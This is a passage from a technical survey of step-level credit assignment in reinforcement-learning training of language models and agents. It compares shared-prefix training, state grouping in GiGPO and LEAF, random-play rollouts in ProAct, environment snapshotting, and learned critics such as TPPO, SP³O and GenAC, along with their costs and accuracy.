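*PrefixFlow* describes a simpler method for responses that share only a prompt. It runs the forward pass over the prompt once, trains on the continuations in ordinary batches while accumulating their gradients for the prompt, and finishes with one backward pass over the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt that made up 83% of each sequence, the update ran up to 4.4 times as fast. In a full training run on questions about long retrieved documents, the update ran 6.1 times as fast, but the whole training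 step ran only 1.9 times as fast because generation and other work did not speed up.

### Late branches and early ones

For step values, the gain from shared computation depends mostly on where the rollouts start. Suppose the policy runs eight rollouts from the same point in a 16,000-token response, either near the end or near the beginning. The times below use the reading and writing speeds from the earlier estimate and assume that other rollouts keep the processor busy.

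| | Prefix of 14,400 tokens | Prefix of 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the eight sequences | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Unique tokens | 27,200 | 116,800 |
| Compression rate | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Generation time, prefix read eight times | 7.9 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Generation time, prefix read once | 4.0 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

Near the end of the response, sharing the prefix halves the generation time and could make an update on the eight sequences up to 4.7 times as fast. Near the beginning, it saves about 1% of the generation time and at most 9% of the update time, because the model still has to write 115,200 new tokens. These early rollouts use most of the compute needed to value every step. In the long case with 100 steps, rollouts from prefixes in the first half of the response produce three-quarters of all the tokens written.

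## Step values without extra model rollouts in GiGPO, LEAF and ProAct

An agent is a language model that works in turns. In each turn it writes reasoning and an action, such as a click or a shell command, and an environment carries out the action and returns the result. Estimating the value of a turn by rollouts takes longer than doing so for a line of mathematics, because every later turn needs a new response from both the model and the environment. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per turn in *ProAct* for a 4-billion-parameter model playing puzzle games.

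At that speed, VinePPO's method is very slow. Running nine rollouts from every prefix of a 50-turn episode needs 9 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 11,475 extra turns, which would take 10 to 19 hours one after another. Running the rollouts in parallel shortens the wait, but the turns within each rollout must still run in sequence.

### Returning the environment to an earlier state

Each rollout must also start with the environment in its state at that point, and feeding the prefix back in does not restore files that a coding agent has deleted or remove packages it has installed. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that the system must restore files and running processes together. If it restores only the files, a running program's memory still holds contents that no longer exist on disk.

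They timed several ways of doing this during tree searches on real software bugs:

| Method | Saving a state | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files and repeat all earlier actions | not needed | 14.2 s |
| E2B, virtual-machine snapshots | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox, virtual-machine snapshots | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed, which in an average step was 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. It also saves while the model is writing its next response. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a similar system, found that the model's response time could hide most of the overhead of even full snapshots, though faster models would hide less.

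Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. But these searches restored a state about once per new step, whereas a rollout restores a state once and then continues to the end of the episode. In the 50-turn example, 50 saves and 450 restores with E2B would take about four minutes, compared with 10 hours for the model turns. The main difficulty for full rollouts is therefore restoring the environment at all. A snapshot of the agent's own machine does not include a live website or a remote database. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents, branches only from turns where it has both a saved filesystem and the matching conversation.

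### Grouping repeated states in GiGPO

GiGPO needs no extra rollouts and doesn't restore environment states, because it compares turns in runs the model has already finished. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) sample eight runs of each task from the same starting point, as GRPO would. The software then finds environment states that occur more than once, in different runs or within one run, and compares what followed each visit.

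Suppose an agent has to buy a particular lamp, and four runs reach the same page of search results. A correct purchase scores 1, and an action's return shrinks by 10% for each turn between it and the purchase.

| Run | Action on the results page | What followed | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the right lamp | Buys it | 0.90 | +0.39 |
| 2, first visit | Opens a wrong lamp | Goes back, opens the right one, buys it | 0.73 | +0.22 |
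| 2, second visit | Opens the right lamp | Buys it | 0.90 | +0.39 |
| 3 | Goes to the next page | Never finds the lamp | 0 | −0.51 |
| 4 | Opens a wrong lamp | Buys it | 0 | −0.51 |

The average return is 0.51, and the step advantage is each visit's return minus that average. GiGPO adds this to an advantage for the whole run, which here is +0.5 for each of the two successes and −0.5 for each of the two failures. One version also divides both advantages by their standard deviations.

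Opening a wrong lamp gets positive credit in run 2, because the agent recovered, and negative credit in run 4. It looks like a poor choice only when the credit is averaged over both runs, which gives −0.14. The baseline pools all five visits, but the credit for each action still depends on a single outcome, so the estimates are noisier than VinePPO's with nine rollouts. Without discounting, both of run 2's visits would have a return of 1, and the detour would look as good as the direct purchase.

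Feng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO, with division | GiGPO, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
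| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The grouping and the extra arithmetic added 0.54 seconds to an update of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper gives less than 0.002%, apparently the fraction 0.0015 with a percent sign added.)

These gains depend on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of distinct states recurred, partly because an untrained agent goes in circles and repeats invalid actions. Late in training, most groups had six to eight visits, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that all eight runs were behaving alike. These large groups may provide little information, since actions can't be ranked if every run took the same one. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

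Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that when reward depends only on the final result, every turn of a failed run has a return of zero, even the useful ones. Their method has a language model read each finished run and mark which requirements each turn met or broke. It scored up to 10 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld, but it adds a model call for every run.

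Two runs that reach the same state can also have different prefixes. For example, both can be on the same results page when one has already rejected five lamps and the other has just arrived. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) objects that GiGPO may therefore compare decisions made after different amounts of progress. The comparison is safe only if the visible state contains everything that affects the rest of the run, as a board position does in many games. *STAPO* (2026) loosens the match further for free text by accepting similar observations instead of identical ones. This produces more groups but increases the risk of mixing unlike situations.

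### Finding shared prefixes afterwards in LEAF

Requiring identical prefixes removes this ambiguity. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) merges a group of finished responses into a tree wherever their opening tokens match, and estimates each prefix's value as the average score of the responses that share it. It uses only overlaps that occur by chance, whereas TreeRL creates branches deliberately.

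*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) estimates step values without extra rollouts for models that answer questions about recorded speech or translate it. It samples eight responses per prompt and chooses up to two token positions where the model was uncertain. At each position, it groups responses that have the same tokens up to that point, and a response that matches no other gets no estimate there. It computes advantages with TreeRL's formula. All tokens after a response's last shared prefix get the same advantage.

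However, responses seldom share long prefixes. Suppose two responses that have matched so far have a 95% chance of sharing the next token. The eight responses form 28 pairs.

| Prefix length | Chance that two responses match | Expected matching pairs among eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 36% | 10 |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 200 tokens | 0.004% | 0.001 |

The exact figures depend on the model, but Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the chance of a match never rises with depth. Selecting positions by matches alone would therefore favor the earliest ones, where responses often share a stock opening, so LEAF uses uncertainty to choose where to look.

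In their tests, 73% to 95% of the chosen positions were usable, depending on the model and task, meaning that at least two responses shared the prefix and received different scores. But the trained models' answers averaged only about 15 to 30 tokens, and 90% of the usable positions came within the first 14 to 39. Thirty-nine tokens would cover 13% of the first section's 300-token solution and 0.2% of its 16,000-token one. Most positions in long reasoning would probably have no estimate, though Gerogiannis and colleagues did not test this. Their use of BLEU scoring also made more positions usable, because BLEU measures word overlap with a reference answer, so small differences in wording change the score. With right-or-wrong scoring, more groups would have identical scores and be unusable.

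LEAF raised BLEU by 1.9 to 8.7 points over GRPO with the same number of responses, in single training runs. It adds no generation or model passes, only some processing of the finished batch. In one comparison, a training step took 8.4 seconds with LEAF and 12.5 with GRPO because the LEAF model wrote shorter answers. In a shorter experiment, using two positions gave better results than using four, six or eight, possibly because the extra estimates were based on too few responses.

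### Pooling similar histories in SCAD

Exact matching treats "find out when the museum opened" and "search for the museum's opening date" as different subtasks, although they lead to the same work. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the same. Its agent has a planning role, which hands out subtasks, and an execution role, which carries them out and returns a report. SCAD groups similar subtasks and similar reports, then merges eight finished runs into a tree of these groups. The value of choosing a subtask is the success rate of the runs that chose it after a matching history.

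Many points in the tree have only one or two visits. SCAD therefore pulls the baseline at each point towards the average for the whole problem:

baseline = (visits × local average + 2 × problem average)/(visits + 2)

If a quarter of the runs on a problem succeed, a point visited by two runs that both succeed has a baseline of (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/4 = 0.625 instead of 1. With ten successful visits, the baseline would be 0.875. The formula does not adjust the values of the choices, so a subtask that only one run tried still has a value of 0 or 1. It stabilises the comparison with the rest of the problem but does not reduce the noise in the comparison between two competing subtasks.

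Even after pooling, only 23.5% of planning visits were at points where the runs had made different choices. Adding the tree's credit raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on text tasks and 1.6 on tasks with images. To check whether larger updates alone explained the gain, Wu and colleagues scaled up all the planning advantages without using the tree. Accuracy on text tasks rose from 44.3% to 44.6%, compared with 46.1% for the full tree. SCAD also trained about 40% faster than GRPO combined with ordinary guidance from a teacher model. This speedup came from having the teacher score short subtasks in parallel instead of reading one long history, not from the tree.

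### Letting a random player finish the game

ProAct estimates step values from rollouts that don't use the language model. In 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, a program that picks moves at random can play more than 1,000 continuations in under 3 seconds. The language model would need 10 to 20 minutes to play a single continuation of 200 moves.

In the GRPO version, the model proposes eight moves from a stored position. Each move's value is its immediate points plus the average discounted return of the random continuations after it, and training compares these values within the group. If an update covers 32 positions with up to four different moves each, it needs at most 128 averages. At 3 seconds each, computing 128 averages takes about six minutes in sequence and less in parallel. Yu and colleagues do not report the effect on total training time.

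Random rollouts estimate a position's value for a random player, which can be far from its value for the model. Training can still work if the better move for a random player is usually also the better move for the model. That is plausible in 2048, where points arrive throughout the game and an open board helps any player. It fails when a move is good only if skilled play follows. Suppose a skilled player wins 90% of the time after move A and 50% after move B, while a random player wins 1% after A and 5% after B. Random rollouts would rank B above A, and more rollouts would only make that wrong ranking more certain. In theory, always choosing the move with the highest random-play value does at least as well as random play, but it can do worse than the current model.

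The experiments are consistent with this. In 2048, ten random rollouts per position gave worse results than ignoring the future, because the estimates were too noisy, while 100 or 1,000 gave better results. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, ten worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues explain that random play rarely solves a level, so the few successes are averaged with many failures. This cannot fully explain the result, because the expected difference between two moves is the same for any number of rollouts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences. With 1,000 rollouts, the model may instead be trained on a precise but misleading ranking of moves.

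Yu and colleagues took a model that had already learned from search examples and trained it further by reinforcement learning with random-play values. Its 2048 score rose from 3,335 to 4,504, and the number of boxes it placed per Sokoban level rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Part of that gain comes from reinforcement learning itself. They also trained the same starting model without random-play values, and the table compares the results on variants of the games.

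| Test | GRPO, without | GRPO, with | PPO, without | PPO, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 on a 3×3 board | 457 | 464 | 487 | 465 |
| 2048 with tiles starting at 3 | 5,820 | 6,014 | 6,249 | 5,818 |
| Sokoban, new levels | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

The GRPO baseline here is weak because it rewards each move only for its immediate points. PPO already has a learned critic that estimates future rewards, and mixing in values from random play lowered PPO's score on both 2048 variants.

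The method needs a simulator that can start from any position and play thousands of moves per second, which few agent environments can do. A coding sandbox may need half a second to restore a state. Random shell commands would also almost never fix a bug, so nearly every state would get a value of zero.

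## Learned value models in place of rollouts, from the PPO critic to GenAC

A critic predicts the value of a prefix from the text alone, so it can be used for any task, whereas random play can replace the language model's rollouts only where a fast simulator exists. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at picking the best next step. Later researchers have changed how critics are trained, what input they receive and whether they reason before predicting a value, usually with far less compute than rollouts need.

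### Cost and accuracy

A critic with P parameters takes 2PL operations to predict the values for a response of L tokens in a single pass and another 6PL to train on it, for a total of 8PL. Nine rollouts from each prefix of a ten-step response take 99PL, about 12 times as many. With 100 steps, the factor rises to 114, because the number of rollouts grows while the critic's operation count stays the same, though the critic also takes up memory.

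Since the average of K rollouts has an expected squared error of V(1 − V)/K, a critic with mean squared error e is as accurate as

K = V(1 − V)/e

rollouts. An error of 0.04, which means predictions that are typically off by 0.2, is worth about six rollouts at V = 0.5 and about two at V = 0.9. Rollouts are harder to beat near 0 and 1, where they nearly always agree.

This rule almost always favors a critic. A single rollout from each prefix of the ten-step response takes 11PL and has a squared error of 0.25 at V = 0.5. The squared error from predicting 0.5 for every prefix never exceeds 0.25. The argument for rollouts must therefore depend on the kind of error a critic makes.

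### Noise and bias

Errors in rollout estimates are random, so they tend to cancel when an update adds up thousands of steps. A critic that overrates a phrase will overrate it every time, so its errors don't cancel in the same way. The harm depends on how the training software turns the critic's predictions into advantages.

One option is to subtract the predicted value before a token from the response's final score. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a badly trained critic then makes the update noisier but leaves its average unchanged. The subtracted number depends only on the prefix, so its effect cancels on average, as described in the first section. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 just before step 3 of the invented solution, where the true value is 0.4. Every possible step 3 then gets 0.1 too little credit on average, and the differences in average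 credit between these steps stay correct.

The other option is to subtract the critic's prediction before a step from its prediction after the step. If the critic also predicts 0.5 after step 3, where the true value is 0.8, the step gets no credit. Sampling more responses does not help, because the critic makes the same mistake on each one.

Computing the advantage from the final score is safer, but it brings back the randomness of a single attempt. The mean squared advantage is V(1 − V) plus the critic's squared error. At V = 0.5, a squared error of 0.04 gives a total of 0.29, and a perfect critic would reduce that by only 14%, to 0.25. At the same V, VinePPO's difference between two averages of nine rollouts has a variance of about 0.06, and its errors are still random.

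PPO can mix the two options through a setting, λ. At λ = 1 the advantage is the final score minus the prediction, and at λ = 0 it is the difference between neighbouring predictions. For values in between, the final score's weight shrinks by a factor of λ with each token of distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, the weight is down to 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end, and the critic's predictions determine nearly all the rest of the advantage.

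Venkatraman and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's comparison covered only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They tried λ = 0.999888, at which the first token of an 8,192-token response receives 40% of the final signal. This setting earned clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 in two runs on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. The reduction in noise seems to have outweighed the small added bias.

A bad critic can also lower accuracy. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains diffusion models that fill in text block by block, reports a drop on GSM8K from 90.3% to 80.7% after adding a critic. It conjectures that prediction errors were large enough to reverse the sign of many advantages, but leaves testing this to future work. At λ = 1, prediction errors cannot reverse the sign if scores are either 0 or 1 and predictions stay between those values.

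### Flat predictions

Mean squared error can make a critic look more useful than it is. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates the error in a response's average value from the error in how the value changes within the response. A critic can have the correct average and still get every difference between prefixes wrong, while one that is 0.2 too high at every prefix gets all those differences right.

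The invented solution shows how a critic's overall error can mislead. The true values at its four prefixes are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.5. A critic that predicts 0.5 at all four has a mean squared error of 0.03, equivalent to about seven rollouts by the break-even rule. If advantages are computed as differences between predictions, step 3 gets an advantage of zero, even though it raises the true value from 0.4 to 0.8, and the routine arithmetic in step 4 gets 0.5.

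Li and colleagues measured values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 rollouts per point, and compared them with a PPO critic's predictions. The measured values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

They trace the flatness to the way the critic learns. Every token in a response has the same target, the final score R, so the average squared error for the response equals

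(mean prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions.

The second term rewards the critic for making its predictions more alike. With unlimited data this would not matter, because the best prediction for each prefix would still be its true value. But training rarely visits the same long prefix twice. Neighbouring tokens also follow almost the same text and move the critic's weights in almost the same direction, so thousands of training targets add little independent information.

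SP³O trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. It needs no rollouts and no larger model. The error in the values, measured relative to each response's average, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
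|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

Training at 16 or 64 points brought the results back towards ordinary PPO. Choosing the three points at random did too, giving 36.6% with the smaller model, so the spacing of the points must matter as well as their number.

### Adding up changes in TPPO

*TPPO* (Tracking-Value PPO), released in October 2026, addresses the same problem by changing what the critic outputs. The name refers to tracking value changes along a response. In one of its examples, a model correctly reaches sin²x = 0 and then writes that the only solution is x = 0. Rollouts show that this false claim lowers the chance of success by 0.99, but the PPO critic's prediction rises by 0.04.

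Such mistakes were common. The researchers compared the critic's predictions with 128 rollouts at each tenth of a response. The predictions moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% of the time at the last checkpoint.

For each token, the TPPO critic outputs a change in the log-odds of success, log(V/(1 − V)), and it converts the running total of these changes into a probability. Step 3 of the invented solution raises the odds of success from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six. By Bayes' rule, the step is therefore six times as likely in an attempt that will succeed as in one that will fail. The critic still learns only from final scores and needs no additional rollouts.

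In a test with a fixed policy and the same loss function for both critics, the new critic got the direction right for 52.7% of the changes, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. Both critics did little better than guessing. Because the policy was fixed, the ordinary critic's failure cannot come mainly from having to track a changing policy.

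The trained models improved much more than one would expect from these percentages. With eight responses per prompt, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The larger model still reached 44.9% with one response per prompt, so a critic may remove the need to sample a group of responses for each prompt.

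Comparisons with PPO call for caution because its results vary a great deal between papers. Li and colleagues got 48.5% from ordinary PPO, more than TPPO's 45.9%, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using nearly the same benchmarks but different training problems. Training data and settings may matter as much as the design of the critic.

At the last four checkpoints, the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with rollout-based ones 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did, which seems to explain TPPO's gain. Most of this difference probably reflects which prefixes each policy produced, however. These runs used λ = 1, where any prediction between 0 and 1 gives the right sign unless all 128 rollouts from a prefix ended the same way as the response. In that case, the rollout-based advantage is exactly zero. Such prefixes were more common in the PPO run. At the last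 checkpoint, rollout values differed between neighbouring points in 48.6% of cases for PPO and 67.6% for TPPO. This gap of 19.0 points is close to the 19.4-point difference in sign agreement, and the two are within two points of each other at all five checkpoints.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

GenAC (generative actor-critic) departs further from PPO by having its critic write a short analysis of the partial solution before scoring it. Shan, Zhong and colleagues, who present the method in *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026), argue that an ordinary critic may be unable to represent the values it is supposed to learn.

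They first tested whether larger critics predict values more accurately. They froze the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained ordinary critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its values. They tuned the learning rate and training length for each size and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, and they estimated the reference value of each prefix from 16 rollouts. All five sizes had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between seeds.

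If, as this finding suggests, a 0.6-billion-parameter critic is about as accurate as an 8-billion-parameter one, it could replace the larger critic and use about a thirteenth of the arithmetic and memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would need about 10 GB of memory, but Shan and colleagues did not train a policy with such a small critic.

Their explanation comes from complexity theory. An ordinary critic computes a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had constructed decision problems in which computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a class of highly parallel problems, which most theorists believe is smaller than the class solvable in polynomial time. If they are right, no ordinary critic can be correct on every input to the constructed problems. A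 critic that writes intermediate steps does more sequential computation, which removes this barrier.

The argument shows that such problems exist, but not that valuing a partial solution in mathematics is one of them. The constructed problems also concern the value of an optimal policy, whereas a critic estimates the success rate of a particular, imperfect one. Generating text overcomes the barrier only if the critic can generate enough of it, and GenAC's critic is limited to 1,024 tokens. An ordinary critic can also read the policy's intermediate steps, which are already in the prefix. SP³O improved predictions without changing the architecture, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from training.

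The GenAC critic keeps the language model's normal output layer. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the policy and the policy's recent average score. The critic reasons for about 300 tokens and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to give the prediction. It first learns the format from analyses written by GPT-5, then improves by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (final score − prediction)². That reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true value.

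GenAC's critic had a lower error than the ordinary critic at every size, improved as it grew and varied less between seeds. With 8 billion parameters, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary critic. Noise in the reference values accounts for up to 0.016 of each figure. Allowing for this noise, the ordinary critic is as accurate as an average of at most about five rollouts per prefix, and GenAC's is as accurate as an average of at most about seven. Both equivalents are probably lower, because many true values lie near 0 or 1.

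The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems. On MATH500 the errors were 0.131 and 0.080, and on GPQA, a set of science questions, they were 0.058 and 0.030. GenAC was also better at ranking alternative next segments. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the candidate with the highest value, as estimated from 32 rollouts.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
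| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Since the reference is noisy here as well, even a perfect critic would score below 100%.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the new critic also keeps the output layer that the language model learned in pretraining and receives information about the policy. Comparing it with a critic that has the same prompt but gives its number immediately would show how much the reasoning helps.

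### What GenAC gains and what it gives back

Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 updates and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. GenAC reached 51.9% in a single run. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and VC-PPO, which trains an ordinary critic before it starts updating the policy, averaged 50.9%. GenAC's net gain over VC-PPO came entirely from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 (+3.8 points) and AMC 2023 (+3.2 points). On the other four benchmarks, the differences ranged from −0.5 to +0.3 points.

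The GenAC paper reports the overhead in arithmetic operations, not hours. The critic writes a 300-token analysis after each segment of about 120 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens for every token of the response. For comparison, the paper calculates VinePPO's compute assuming four rollouts per segment and an average response of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Arithmetic per update, PPO = 1 | Extra tokens written per response token |
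|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.6 | 0 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0 |
| GenAC | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| VinePPO | 4.3 | 34 |

GenAC saves less compute than an ordinary critic, but it generates about 14 times fewer extra tokens than VinePPO. The gap with VinePPO widens as responses get longer, because the critic's analyses do not lengthen with them.

However, the figure of 2.1 assumes that the critic processes each response once and reuses that work for all the prefixes it scores. An inference engine can do this while the critic generates text, but ordinary training software processes a shared prefix again for every sequence. A 2,048-token response gives the critic about 17 training sequences of roughly 1,300 tokens each. Their total length is 11 times that of the response, but the calculation assumes 3.5 times. Without prefix sharing in training, GenAC would need about 4.6 times as much arithmetic as PPO, slightly more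 than VinePPO needs.

The critic can be trained on only some of the analyses it writes. Shan and colleagues calculate that training it on about one in 33 would reduce the total to about 1.3 times PPO's, again assuming shared prefixes. They did not test how this would affect accuracy.

Including the critic's initial training, the GenAC run took 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the GRPO run. With that much arithmetic, GRPO could have sampled about 36 responses per problem instead of eight. The training curves suggest that GRPO was levelling off, so more updates might not have closed its 1.9-point gap with GenAC, but more responses per problem might have.

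### Critics that fall behind the policy

A critic learns the values of earlier versions of the policy, so its estimates can be out of date. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a related problem with reward models. As the policy changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Rollouts from the current policy avoid the critic's problem because they measure that policy's values directly.

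GenAC's prompt tells the critic the policy's size and recent average score, which rises as training goes on. Including this information lowered the critic's error from 0.058 to 0.051. Despite its general ability, GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when given the same information but no training on the task. That is about as accurate as averaging two rollouts when V = 0.5.

Venkatraman and colleagues instead limit the effect of the critic's errors. Their method, TETHER, subtracts a mixture of the critic's prediction and the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. The critic's weight in the mixture starts at zero and moves after each update towards the weight that would have made the mixture predict the final scores best. The update stays unbiased because the weight is always computed from earlier batches.

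TETHER earned higher rewards than the critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the plain group average on two, tied with it on one and lost to it on Sudoku. The critic ended up with its largest weight on Sudoku, although training with the critic alone did worst there. The TETHER paper suggests that a poor critic holds the policy back early in training and that the lost progress is hard to recover, even after the critic becomes accurate.

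Another of their methods gives the critic information that the policy cannot see, such as the correct answer or the completed Sudoku grid. The update stays unbiased as long as this information does not depend on the rest of the response. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. The critic only has to read the extra text, which should take much less compute than writing analyses as GenAC does. All these experiments used 4-billion-parameter models. They compared methods at equal numbers of responses, not equal compute, and the critics needed separate processors.

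### Guessing where to run rollouts in SAPO

A learned model can also help choose where to run rollouts. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) uses one to label the steps of a solution. A process reward model, called the verifier, scores every step, and the largest drop between neighbouring scores marks the likely first error. The policy then runs rollouts only from just before and just after that step. If some rollouts from before the step succeed and none from after it do, the method accepts that step as the first error.

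An eight-step solution therefore needs rollouts at two points, compared with three for binary search and eight for Math-Shepherd's method. A 100-step solution would still need two, while binary search would need about seven. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia RTX 3090, labelling took a third to a half of the arithmetic and time that Math-Shepherd's method took.

SAPO uses fewer rollouts but does not search further when the guess is wrong. If rollouts succeed from both before and after the suspected step, it relabels that step as correct and assumes, without testing, that the next one contains the error. If they fail from both points, it also marks the preceding step as wrong, but no earlier ones. Either correction finds the first error only if the guess was off by one step.

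After three rounds of training, the verifier's proposed labels were wrong for 51% to 55% of GSM8K solutions and for 63% to 76% of solutions to MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Even so, replacing the guided checks with checks at random steps lowered final GSM8K accuracy from 41.6% to 40.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 34.2% to 31.7% for a one-billion-parameter model. Continuing with binary search from the verifier's guess would correct the wrong labels with a few more rollouts.

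Chen and colleagues also measured lag directly by pairing the verifier from the first round with the policy from the third. On GSM8K, the verifier's error rate was 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher than with the first-round policy, while retraining the verifier lowered the rate by 4 to 7 points. On these short problems, the verifier's limited ability caused much more error than its age did. Their models had at most 2 billion parameters, so the result might differ for stronger policies that change more during training.

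### Replacing simulations after training in PROPA

*PROPA* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses rollouts during training and a learned model afterwards, in a system that answers questions about images. For each training problem, the system grows a search tree over 25 rounds. In each round it adds four possible next steps and simulates each to a final answer, for up to 100 simulations per problem. The success rates in the tree become the rewards for the individual steps.

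A process reward model then learns to predict these rates from the trees of the final training epoch. When the system answers new questions, it searches in the same way but uses this model's predicted values instead of running simulations. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MathVision to 44.7%, compared with 35.5% for a single step-by-step answer. On Trance, a test of identifying how the objects in a scene changed between two pictures, it lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 62.8%.

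None of this reduces the compute needed for training. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on three datasets took 114 hours in total on four A100 processors, compared with 55 and 36 hours for two GRPO baselines. But the end of training is a good time to replace rollouts with a learned value model. The policy no longer changes, so the learned values stay current and every later question benefits from the same set of rollouts. Using the value model during training would require collecting new trees whenever the policy had changed too much.

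### When to use a critic and when to use rollouts

A critic suits long responses. It also suits agents in environments that the system cannot restore to an earlier state, because it needs only the record of what happened. Training a critic makes more sense when the compute for its initial training can serve many updates. At λ = 1, the critic's errors add only noise to the gradient estimate.

Rollouts are preferable to a learned critic when responses are short, when there is too little memory for a second model, or when a run is so brief that the critic would spend much of it learning. They also suit training that depends on small differences between neighbouring steps, which a critic will miss if its predictions barely change from step to step, no matter how many responses it processes.

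A system that trains with a critic can still use a few rollouts to check it. Running 128 rollouts at nine points in each of 64 responses takes about 74,000 rollouts, as many as VinePPO uses in 1.6 updates. This check would be practical every hundred updates or so, and it would show whether the critic's predictions follow the changes in value within a response. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest future work on adjusting λ to the critic's accuracy, which this check would measure.
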